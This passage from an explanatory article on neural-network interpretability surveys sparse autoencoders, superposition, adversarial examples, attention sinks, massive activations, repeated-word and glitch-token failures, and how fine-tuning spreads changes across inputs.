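L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises every feature in use, weighted by λ, so the autoencoder learns to describe each input with only a few features. A common variant drops the second term and keeps only the k strongest features on each input.

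Sparse autoencoders had early successes on InceptionV1, a Google image classifier from 2014. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that they recovered curve detectors absent from the earlier neuron-by-neuron catalogue and split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features. The need for sparse autoencoders may vary by layer. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) trained small classifiers on a few neurons at a time and found that the early layers of language models represent many features through combinations of neurons, while the middle layers have neurons that seem to represent one feature each.

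The pentagon also shows how the method can fail. When features 0 and 2 are active together, an autoencoder with exactly the right five directions can rebuild the activations perfectly either by using both features at strength 1, with a penalty of 2λ, or by using feature 1 alone at strength 0.618, with a penalty of 0.618λ. The penalty therefore favours the false description, and an investigator would see feature 1 switched on, with no sign that it was absent from the input.

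Knowing the directions does not show which connections matter either. In the pentagon, WᵀW contains a connection of 0.309 from feature 0 to feature 1, although the task only requires the network to copy each feature to itself. Researchers at Anthropic later studied such connections in further toy models and called them interference weights. For anyone tracing circuits, their work means that a list of the connections between features mixes the ones the network needs with by-products of packing, which can be large. An intervention may also miss an unintended coupling if the experimenter chooses the wrong input. Switching on feature 0 by itself leaves the reading of feature 1 at zero, because the bias cancels the false signal, but switching it on while feature 2 is active raises that reading to 0.308.

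Enthusiasm for autoencoders had faded by 2025. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a September 2026 survey on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that different teams got different dictionaries from the same model, and that a feature labelled "God" could respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no visible connection to God. In practical uses such as lie detection, autoencoders generally did no better than simpler methods. They can also extract tidy-looking features from networks with random weights. A feature found by an autoencoder is therefore weak evidence that the network packed that feature in, though none of this disproves superposition.

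### Adversarial examples as fragile patterns in the data

If interference occurs in real networks, someone should be able to trigger it deliberately. Adversarial examples look like a case of this. They are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice, yet the network gives a confident wrong answer. However, an earlier explanation attributes adversarial examples to the data.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, use "feature" for any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it goes with the label on average:

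E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if this remains true when an attacker makes the worst permitted small change δ to every image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A feature can be useful without being robust. For example, a faint texture might appear consistently in photographs of cats, so a network would classify them better by relying on it, but an attacker could reverse the texture by changing each pixel slightly. On this reading, the altered image contains a real sign of the wrong class that people cannot see.

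Their main experiment tested this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

1. Train an ordinary network on the photographs.
2. Pick a target class for each training image, and alter the image slightly until the network assigns it to that class.
3. Label the altered image with the target class. To a person it is now simply mislabelled: a dog, say, with the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

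When the target classes were random, the new network classified 63.3 per cent of the test photographs correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 95.3 per cent for training on the original photographs. In another version, a fixed rule determined the target, so every dog might be labelled "cat". The features a person could see in these images then consistently matched the wrong label, and a network that learned from them would have misclassified ordinary photographs. The network trained on these images still scored 43.7 per cent, so the alterations must have carried information that holds for real photographs.

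This also explains why an attack designed for one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the mislabelled images, and attacks on the original network most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from those images. We would expect this if networks trained on similar data pick up the same fragile patterns.

### Adversarial examples as interference

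Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that an attacker exploits many small overlaps between features at once. Suppose 400 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, some positively and some negatively (the figures are invented). The attacker nudges each feature by 0.02 in whichever direction raises the target's reading. Each nudge adds 0.002, and together they add 0.8, which could be enough to change the answer. If the directions were random, most of the nudges would cancel and the total would typically be about 0.04, so random noise of the same size is nearly harmless.

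They tested the idea on toy networks that squeezed 100 features into 20 dimensions, and varied the amount of packing by changing how often the features were active. When they repeated the attack that Elhage and colleagues had used, vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension (a correlation of about 0.99). Making the networks more robust through adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs to the training data, also reduced packing. The average overlap between features was about twice as large in an ordinary network as in a robust one. But the amount of packing did not fully explain vulnerability, which dipped when features formed opposite pairs, and the robust networks withstood attacks better than their level of packing predicted.

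Gorton and Lewis's evidence from ResNet18, a real image classifier, is less direct because nobody can set the amount of superposition in such a network. Autoencoders rebuilt the activations more accurately when the network had been through adversarial training, which they take as a sign of less packing. A strong attack that adjusts the image in many steps raised the number of active autoencoder features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while a simpler one-step attack raised it only to 128. The larger increase fits the interference account, but an autoencoder might use extra features to describe any unusual activations, whatever their cause.

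Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, avoided autoencoders by studying a network's final layer. This layer scores each class c by measuring how far the activations lie along a direction w_c, which anyone can read from the weights. In their toy task, each input held separate pieces of evidence for each class, and the right answer was the class with the most evidence. For a network that first squeezes the input through a table of weights Wₑ, they proved that the most efficient change δ for moving an input from class j to class k is

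δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j)

In the pentagon, an attack from class 0 to class 2 changes the evidence for the five classes in these proportions:

| Class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in evidence | −1.81 | 0 | +1.81 | +1.12 | −1.12 |

If the five directions were perpendicular, only classes 0 and 2 would change. The changes to classes 3 and 4 result entirely from the overlaps and make no sense in terms of the task. We can therefore use the theory to predict what an attack will look like.

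The predictions held in the toy networks. Attacks found by trial and error closely matched the ones the formula predicted, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, where 1 means the same direction and random changes score about 0. When the network had one dimension per class, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed, because every change that altered the answer also altered which class actually had the most evidence.

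How often an attack on one network worked on another, separately trained network depended on correlations in the data. When the inputs were unrelated to each other, the networks arranged their features differently, and attacks transferred 5 per cent of the time. When the inputs came in linked pairs, the rate was 33 per cent. Correlations that tied all the classes together led every network to nearly the same arrangement, and the rate was 98 per cent.

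Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a type of image classifier, with a narrow layer before the final one. They measured how well the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on classes other than the original and the target. For CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and only 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional version was a poor classifier, with an accuracy of 58.7 per cent against 89.3. In a more realistic test, they left out the narrow layer and increased weight decay, a standard training technique that keeps weights small. This reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that networks can be vulnerable without it.

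### What each explanation struggles with

The mislabelled images are the hardest result for the interference account to explain. If an attack only exploited an accidental layout of directions in one network, a new network trained on the altered images should learn nothing about real photographs. Gorton and Lewis answer that the alterations contain useful combinations of features, but they did not test this theoretical explanation. The pentagon gives it some support, because the attack on class 2 adds real evidence for class 2 as well as irrelevant evidence for class 3, and a second network could learn from the real evidence. Repeating the mislabelling in a toy network where interference is the only weakness would be informative.

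The wide vision transformers are also a problem for this explanation. Attacks on them still succeeded, but overlaps in the final layer predicted little about those attacks. The interference may have occurred in earlier layers instead, but measuring it would require first finding the features in those layers.

Attacks that a new network learns nothing from are hard to explain with the account based on fragile patterns. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some in 2019, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that vulnerability may have other causes. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how common such attacks are in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They trained four more copies of a CIFAR-10 network from different random starting points and checked whether images that fooled the original also changed the copies' answers. They counted an attack as specific to the original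 if it moved the copies less than a tenth as far as the typical difference between real images of the two classes. About 64 per cent of successful attacks met that standard when each pixel could change by at most 1 step of brightness out of 255, compared with 0.2 per cent when the limit was 8 steps.

The attacks specific to one network were also fragile. When Crawford and colleagues designed attacks not to transfer, small random crops, rotations and colour changes restored the right answer for about 86 per cent of the images, compared with under 5 per cent for ordinary attacks. A training method that smooths out sharp changes in the network's error cut the share of network-specific attacks at the weakest setting from 64 to 28 per cent, but manipulating the patterns that the copies shared took as large a change as before. This suggests that many weak attacks exploit irregular spots in one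 trained network that don't correspond to anything in the data.

Testing a failure on retrained copies is therefore an easy early step in diagnosis, though it cannot distinguish fragile patterns from interference. An error that appears in every copy could come from a pattern in the data or from an arrangement of features that the data imposed on all of them. If only one copy makes the error, the cause could be an irregular spot in that copy or an arrangement of features that the data left to chance.

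### Cammarata's re-examination

This leaves open how much real networks pack unrelated concepts together. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), the interpretability researcher Nick Cammarata argues that they do so very little. Cammarata works at the AI company Goodfire and co-wrote *Zoom In* (2020), the essay that presented the standard example of such packing.

That example was a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over a set of dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah took this to mean that the network was storing "car" among the dog neurons so that later neurons could read it back. Cammarata later re-examined the circuit and found that no later neuron reads that combination, so the circuit does not store "car" in the sense they proposed. He knows of no other published circuit that stores a concept among unrelated neurons and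 then reads it back.

He also reinterprets the neuron for cats and cars as a detector of V shapes, such as a cat's pointed face or the front of a car seen at an angle. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and that rounded shapes have the opposite effect. The Hindustan Times adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face. These cases matter because the description "cats and cars" does not predict them. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision of 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

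Cammarata instead proposes recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and develops others from it during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result would call the mixture arbitrary. Another neuron responded to "pr", to strings of encoded web addresses and to some Bengali text. The addresses and the Bengali, once decoded and translated, also turned out to be "pr" words, according to passages of the essay that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter, thezvi.

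Cammarata's experiments with InceptionV1 bear more directly on superposition. Researchers had been able to make sense of almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer. He retrained it with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, with one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds. They were not the most mixed, as they should have been if limited capacity forces unrelated concepts together.

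The toy models could not have shown this, because their features were mostly independent random numbers. A broad concept is useful only if the narrow concepts under it have something in common, and in that data they did not. In real photographs they often do. Even in the vision transformers that Stevinson and colleagues used as evidence for interference, similar classes such as cat and dog had closer directions. Some overlap in real networks therefore reflects similarity in meaning, although it can still cause errors.

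### What the 90 per cent measures

The essay's most quoted figures come from an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of its neuron poles (the positive or negative sides of a neuron's range) have one main function, about 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. The method is to examine the text that activates a neuron, using AI tools to help, and look for what the examples share.

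The result depends on how weak a response the examiner includes. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether that counts as one job or several is a matter of judgement. Cammarata acknowledges this in a note and warns against treating the score as precise. The result also depends on the tool used. The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated jobs until he noticed that it often fires when the next word is "boat". The tool had missed this pattern because it examined only the preceding text.

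In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. Mowshowitz points out that the jump to 90 per cent compares different models, since GPT-2 XL is older and smaller. The Hindustan Times reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata re-examined 500 randomly chosen neurons from GPT-2 XL and judged that about 70 per cent had one main meaning. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Since the network had not changed, the whole rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent must come from better tools, a different standard, or both. The central question about the audit is how much each contributed.

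Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose. According to IBTimes UK, he thinks several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic and that the work is "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". The Hindustan Times reports that he also doubts that understanding some of what a neuron does guarantees a complete picture, because a neuron for pointed objects might do something quite different in combination with a neuron for socks.

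Weak activations make this objection more serious. In toy networks trained to compute absolute values, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others. Their strongest responses therefore appeared to reflect a single feature, even though the neurons were in superposition. An audit that concentrates on strong responses would count such a neuron as representing one feature, so it can give a high score despite the packing it is meant to rule out.

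*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that polysemantic neurons and superposition are different. Two features can be at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to two neurons. Both neurons then respond to both features, but the features don't interfere. Interference can also occur when each neuron has exactly one meaning. The 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL all write their results into a shared list of 1,600 numbers per token, which allows at most 1,600 mutually perpendicular directions, so their outputs would have to overlap.

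Cammarata's practical advice to study neurons directly has independent support. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a language model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features. On a subject-verb agreement test, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. This weakens the case that analysis must start with an autoencoder, but a small set of neurons can control a behaviour even if some of them have more than one meaning.

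### What would decide the matter

An ingenious rater, or an AI model, can find a common theme in almost anything. A blind test could show how much this generosity contributes to the result. Researchers could merge the texts that activate two randomly chosen neurons and hide these artificial mixtures among the real neurons. If the raters found one main meaning in many of the mixtures, the 90 per cent figure would be weak evidence.

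Researchers need a causal test to tell whether a network uses a neuron's weak activations. They could delete only the weak activations that do not fit the neuron's supposed meaning and measure how much worse the model predicts text. If predictions don't change, those activations were noise or leftovers, as Cammarata's account would allow. If predictions get worse on the topics that seemed unrelated, the network was using the neuron for those topics too.

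The two theories also predict different failures. Suppose a neuron first learned to detect alarms, grew to cover shrill sounds, and now helps mark the violin letter as urgent. "Whistle" and "piccolo" should then cause the same error, but "cello" should not. If the cause is interference between unrelated features, the words that trigger the error should not share a theme such as shrillness, and the error may depend on which other words appear with them. Retraining with a wider layer should then make such errors rarer. If the data do not determine how features are arranged, retraining at the same width from a new random start should move the errors to different combinations of words.

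## The case that the architecture creates the coupling

If an error persists after retraining with balanced data, wider layers and new random starts, the network's architecture may be the cause, since all the retrained copies share it. On this view, the built-in operations sometimes give a network no direct way to do something simple. The network then learns a workaround, which can fail on unanticipated inputs. The best-studied workaround involves attention, the operation that moves information between words in a language model.

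### Why attention weights must sum to one

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The attention block consists of many heads working in parallel. From each token's activations, a head computes three short lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. To update token i, it scores every token j up to and including i by how well j's key matches i's query:

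sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

Here d is the length of the lists. A mask hides the later tokens, because the model has to learn to predict them. An operation called softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values:

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

output = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

The weights are always positive and sum to one, which is a problem for specialised heads. One head in Google's Gemma 7B, for example, responds to apostrophes. Most of the time there is no apostrophe, and the head should add nothing. Giving every token a low score cannot achieve this, as an example with five tokens shows.

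| Scores | Weight on token 1 | Weight on each of tokens 2–4 | Weight on token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| All at −5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Token 1 at 5, the rest at 0 | 0.974 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Token 1 at 5, token 5 at 8, the rest at 0 | 0.047 | 0.0003 | 0.952 |

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so lowering them all equally changes nothing, and the head still adds an average of five irrelevant values. The third row shows the workaround, in which token 1 has a high score by default and a value close to zero, so the head outputs almost nothing. When a real match appears, as in the last row, its score exceeds the default and the head switches on.

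### Attention sinks on the first token

Trained language models put spare attention on the opening tokens of a text. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) named these tokens attention sinks. Because of the causal mask, the first token is the only one that every position can attend to, so training can easily make it the default place for spare attention.

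Xiao and colleagues wanted to reduce the memory a model uses to store the keys and values of earlier tokens when it writes a long text. Engineers had tried keeping only the most recent ones, but when Llama-2-13B kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, its perplexity was 5,158. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text; at 5, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.) Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 lowered the perplexity to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their positions mattered far more than their meaning.

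The third row of the table shows why the collapse happens. Deleting token 1 removes about 148 of the 152 units in the softmax denominator, so the weight on each of the other four tokens rises from 0.007 to 0.25. Every head that was switched off now adds irrelevant information.

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) confirms that the first token's values are unusually small, as the workaround requires. The token's keys are also small, but they point in a direction that matches other tokens' queries.

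### A few enormous activations

The sink depends on another oddity, which Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In LLaMA2-7B, a middle layer computes roughly 40,000 activations for a short sentence, and about four of them are huge. The largest is around 2,000, while the median of all the activations is about 0.2. The huge activations belong to the first token and the first full stop or line break, and they always occupy the same two positions in a token's list of activations.

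Setting these four activations to zero cut the model's average accuracy on five standard tests from 68.95 to 36.75 per cent. Setting four activations of ordinary size to zero had no such effect. Fixing the four huge activations at their averages over many texts left accuracy at 68.94 per cent. The model therefore depends on them being large but does not use them to carry information about the text. They work like constants that training has stored in the activations because the model has no better place for them.

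Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how these spikes arise and turn into sinks:

1. The first token can attend only to itself. Its attention output is therefore a fixed transformation of its own activations, with nothing from other tokens mixed in.
2. This transformation pushes the activations towards one particular direction. An early feed-forward block responds roughly to the square of the activations' component along that direction, so it produces enormous values in a few positions.
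3. Each block adds its output to a running total. The middle blocks add amounts hundreds of times smaller than the spike, so it persists until a block near the end cancels it.
4. Before each block, a normalisation step rescales the activations to a fixed overall size. The spike dominates that size, so rescaling shrinks everything else to almost nothing.
5. The first token therefore looks nearly the same to every later attention head, whatever word it is. Its key is nearly constant, and heads can learn queries that match it.

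Suppose a token has 4,096 activations, two of them at 2,500 and −1,500 and the rest at 0.2. Normalisation turns these values into about 55, −33 and 0.004. If all 4,096 had been 0.2, each would have become 1. The two large activations therefore remove almost all trace of the word from the normalised values.

In the seven models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested, between 98 and 99.9 per cent of the tokens in the vocabulary produced a spike when placed first in the sequence. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, narrowed the trigger further, to a single number among the inputs to the feed-forward block.

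If step 1 is right, any token that attends only to itself should become a sink. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, tested this by forcing the sixteenth token of ordinary sentences to attend only to itself. In Llama-2-7B, the share of heads that gave this token, on average, more than 30 per cent of their attention rose from under 1 per cent to 84 per cent. The share also rose in four other models, though only from 4 to 15 per cent in Mistral-7B. Changing the position code on the first token's key made little difference.

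### The repeated-word failure

Some language models cannot keep repeating a word. After many repetitions of "poem", for example, LLaMA-1 started writing about the United States in the nineteenth century. Nothing obvious in the training data explains this, since repeating a word is about the simplest pattern a text can have. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025), Yona, Shumailov and colleagues traced the failure to the mechanism that marks the first token.

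Yona and colleagues first noticed that in LLaMA-2's middle layers, the repeated words received about as much attention as the first token of a normal sentence. The overall size of the repeated words' activations also grew with each repetition until it approached that of the first token. To find neurons that might produce both effects, they ranked the neurons in an early layer by how much each added to the first token's activations, then set the leading candidates to zero. This ablation shrank the activations of both the first token and the repeated words. Two neurons were responsible in LLaMA-2, and the team found one or two such "sink neurons" in each of LLaMA-1, Llama-3 and Mistral.

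In LLaMA-2, the heads of the first attention layer tend to attend to any token other than the current one. The first token has no other token to attend to, so the mask forces it to attend to itself. Its attention output therefore contains only its own value, and this triggers the sink neurons. A long run of identical words produces the same output, so repetition triggers them too.

Suppose a prompt opens with five ordinary tokens, followed by n copies of "poem". At the last copy, a head gives each opening token a score 3 higher than each "poem". The opening tokens then receive a share of the attention equal to

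5e³ / (5e³ + n)

| Copies of "poem" | Attention on the opening tokens |
|---|---|
| 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 4,000 | 2% |

The rest goes to copies of "poem", which all have the same value in the first layer, so their average is also that value. As n grows, the output approaches what the head would compute for a single "poem" with nothing before it. Yona and colleagues proved that this happens for a transformer as a whole. Position codes do not prevent it, because they affect only the queries and keys, and only within fixed limits. The repetitions needed to create a sink ranged from about 450 in LLaMA-1 to 4,000 in Llama-3.

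Kiya and colleagues' results support this explanation. In Llama-3.2-3B, a text made of one repeated token produced massive activations at every position. Inserting a different token near the start stopped the massive activations from that point on. The effect was weaker and less regular in Mistral and Pythia.

Yona and colleagues also used the explanation to design a repair. They recorded the sink neuron's activation at the second token, where it is normally low, and held it at that value for every later token, which left the first token's sink intact. In the examples they show, the repaired model kept repeating the word. They call the side effects on five standard benchmarks negligible, and LLaMA-2's scores changed by only −0.18 to +0.97 points. But Mistral lost 0.48 to 1.11 points on all five, which looks more like a small real drop than noise.

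The explanation is incomplete. Some words, such as "dust", do not create sinks in LLaMA-2 however often they occur, and the account of how its first layer detects the first token did not hold for the other models. The ablation shows that the neurons cause the enlarged activations, but the evidence that those activations cause the wandering text comes mostly from a few repaired examples.

Sinks also do not explain every failure with repeated words. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) studied five small models that miscount repeated words in a list. The models' attention was spread almost equally widely in failures and successes, which ruled out attention collapse as the cause.

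### Image patches reused as storage

Vision transformers divide an image into small patches and treat each patch as a token. Their feature maps, which show what the network has computed for each part of the image, often contain isolated bright spots in plain areas such as sky. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet and colleagues traced the spots to patches with unusually large activations. They proposed that the network was overwriting patches that carried little information with information about the whole image. When they retrained networks with a few extra tokens, called registers, that corresponded to no part of the image, the large activations disappeared from the patches. This worked for three training methods, DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III.

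*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) achieved much the same without retraining. It traced the outliers to a small set of neurons, as Yona and colleagues had done in language models, and moved those neurons' large activations from the patches to an extra, untrained token. This cleaned up the maps and brought performance close to that of networks trained with registers. Evidently the network needed somewhere to put the large activations, but an untrained token was enough.

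It is less clear what the registers store. Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced every register's activations, at every layer, with averages over 10,000 images. The largest network still classified 87.0 per cent of test images correctly, the same share as before the replacement, so its classifications did not depend on image-specific information in the registers. But *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (2026) reports that registers retain details of the scene. Both findings can be true, because a network may store information that it does not use for a given task.

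Sun, Chen and colleagues also found an exception to a purely architectural explanation. Massive activations appeared in large vision transformers trained with CLIP or DINOv2, but not in one of the same size trained with MAE. Whether a network develops the workaround that the architecture makes possible therefore depends on its training.

### Glitch tokens

Another kind of failure starts with the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. Developers usually build it before training the network, by giving frequent strings of characters their own tokens. If they build the tokeniser from one collection of text and train the network on another, some tokens may almost never appear in training.

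Rumbelow and Watkins discovered the consequences in GPT-2 and GPT-3. Their 2023 post, *SolidGoldMagikarp*, is named after one such token, a Reddit username. Prompts containing these "glitch tokens" produced bizarre replies, including insults. Many of the tokens also made GPT-3's answers vary at a setting where the same prompt should always give the same answer.

In *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), Land and Bartolo showed how to find such tokens from the weights, without waiting for a failure. Each token enters the network as a list of weights called an embedding. Training updates an embedding only when its token appears, but weight decay, if applied to every embedding, shrinks it at every step. If each step shrinks it by 0.003 per cent, an embedding whose token never appears keeps only 5 per cent of its original length after 100,000 steps. An unusually short embedding is therefore a warning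 sign that its token may have rarely appeared in training.

Some models use the same weights for reading and writing tokens, which makes length less informative. For these models, Land and Bartolo use the direction of the weights that give each token its score as the next word. Training changes these weights in proportion to y − p, as in the horse example. A token that never appears in training is never the right answer, so its y is always 0 and every update lowers its score. All unused tokens receive similar updates, so their weights end up pointing in similar directions. Land and Bartolo look for tokens whose weights point in nearly the same direction as those of known unused tokens, such as placeholders, then check them by prompting the model to repeat them.

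Neither the data account nor the architectural one fully explains glitch tokens. No pattern in the training text connected the username to insults, and the network's design would have caused no trouble if the two collections had matched. *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes splitting the affected text into different tokens without changing the network's weights, a repair that fits this diagnosis. A similar check on the violin letter would be quick. "Violin" is probably too common to be a glitch token, but the letter might contain an unusual product code that is one.

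### What happens when engineers change attention

If sinks exist because softmax weights must sum to one, removing that constraint should remove the sinks. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved a version of this for a simple task. The network must output zero until a trigger token appears, and at the trigger it must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the opening marker. Any single-layer softmax network that does this almost perfectly must put nearly all its attention on the opening marker at every position other than the trigger. In a network with several layers, at least one layer must do so for at least one of those positions. A network that replaces softmax with ReLU, whose attention weights can all be zero, can solve the task perfectly with no attention on the marker.

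A smaller change is to add 1 to the softmax denominator. In the example where all five scores were −5, the weights then sum to about 0.03 instead of 1, so the head contributes almost nothing. OpenAI's gpt-oss gives each head an adjustable term for the same purpose, according to *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026). The old workaround can persist even with such a term. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that the first token can still receive substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, which has a similar term.

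Gating has a stronger effect. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output Y by a gate between 0 and 1, computed from the current token's activations X:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

W is a table of learned weights, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. When the gate is near zero, the head adds almost nothing, wherever its attention goes. In a model with 15 billion weights, the gate cut the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent and the average largest activation from 1,053 to 94. A gate that ignored the input left 36.4 per cent of attention on the first token, so most of the drop depends on being able to switch a head off when its output isn't needed for the current token.

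Sun, Canziani and colleagues found the same when they trained models with 7 billion weights from scratch, changing one part of the design at a time. Gating reduced the proportion of heads with a strong sink from 46.0 to 4.5 per cent. Adding a second normalisation step after each block instead cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 but left the sink proportion at 44.7 per cent. Sinks can therefore form without massive activations, though the two usually occur together.

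Some failures became less severe as the sinks weakened. When Qiu and colleagues extended their models to texts of 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on a test of long-text skills and the ordinary one scored 31.7. At 32,000 tokens, a length both had trained on, they scored 79.8 and 79.5, so the sink did little harm at familiar lengths. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes how Gemma-3's activations exceeded the largest number a common 16-bit format can hold and turned into infinities, a failure that smaller activations should also prevent.

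The obvious test for the repeated-word failure is to give a gated model several thousand copies of one word. The attention heads still could not distinguish the copies from a single token, because gating does not change how softmax averages identical values. But if the model has no sink neurons that the copies can trigger, it should keep repeating the word for longer than an ungated model. If it stopped just as soon, the sink would probably not be the main cause.

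Another experiment by Sun, Canziani and colleagues provides the strongest evidence against a purely architectural account. They kept the ordinary design but trained the model to predict only tokens that had at least about 1,000 tokens before them. The proportion of sink heads fell from 46 to 13 per cent, and with a minimum of about 2,000 it fell to 1.2 per cent. They conclude that sinks mainly help a model ignore distant text when predicting from a short context. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin also attribute sinks to the training objective in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), and gating did not have its usual effect in their experiments. However, their models had only about a million weights, so the results are weak evidence about large ones. A model that has to switch heads off ends up with a sink because of softmax, but the training task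 determines how often it has to do so.

### Whether a sink is a defect

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks are useful. Each attention layer mixes information between tokens, and after many layers the representations of different words could become too alike to tell apart. Attention to a nearly empty first token mixes in almost nothing, so it slows this blurring. Sinks also accompanied good training in experiments by Sun, Canziani and colleagues. Badly chosen settings generally reduced them, and doubling the training text raised the proportion of sink heads from 46 to 63 per cent.

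A transformer needs some way to keep a head quiet, but it doesn't have to use sinks, since the gated models predict text at least as well without them. Punctuation marks can attract attention because they gather information from the words before them, so heavy attention alone doesn't show that a token is there to keep heads quiet. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) therefore also requires the token's value to be small, and tests the interpretation by intervention.

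The distinction matters for repair. Xiao and colleagues found that deleting the first token's sink from a finished model breaks the model, because thousands of heads rely on that sink. The neurons that produce the sink also respond to the thousandth repetition of "poem", but that response serves no purpose. Yona and colleagues could suppress it with little harm to the model because they left the first token alone.

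## The case that training spreads a change through shared representations

The remaining explanation for the violin letter is later training. Suppose the company's model sorted the letter correctly at first. The company then fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on a small batch of complaints about noisy machinery. The model now marks the letter as urgent, although the batch mentioned no violins. Fine-tuning changes weights that the model also uses for other inputs, so training on one kind of input can alter behaviour on another if both depend on the same internal directions.

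### How one training step reaches other inputs

Let θ stand for all the weights, f(x) for an output score on input x, and L(x) for the error on a training example x. The gradient ∇L(x) lists how fast the error rises as each weight increases. A basic training step moves the weights in the opposite direction, at a learning rate η:

Δθ = −η ∇L(x)

When the weights change slightly, the score on some other input x′ changes by about the dot product of its own gradient with that change (multiply matching entries, then add):

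Δf(x′) ≈ ∇f(x′) · Δθ

Putting the first line into the second gives the rule:

Δf(x′) ≈ −η ∇f(x′) · ∇L(x)

If the two gradients involve different weights, their dot product is zero and the update doesn't change the score on x′. If the dot product is nonzero, the score on x′ rises or falls, even though x′ was never in the training data. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) derives a version of this result for classifiers, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies it to the first token of a language model's reply.

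The simplest case is a linear readout, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results. The gradient of its score with respect to the weights is the list of activations. Suppose one activation responds only to code and another responds equally to code and chat. Code produces the activations (1, 0.6) and chat produces (0, 0.6). A training step that adds 0.1 times code's activations to the weights changes them by (0.1, 0.06).

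| Input | Activations | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Code | (1, 0.6) | 0.1 × 1 + 0.06 × 0.6 = 0.136 |
| Chat | (0, 0.6) | 0.1 × 0 + 0.06 × 0.6 = 0.036 |

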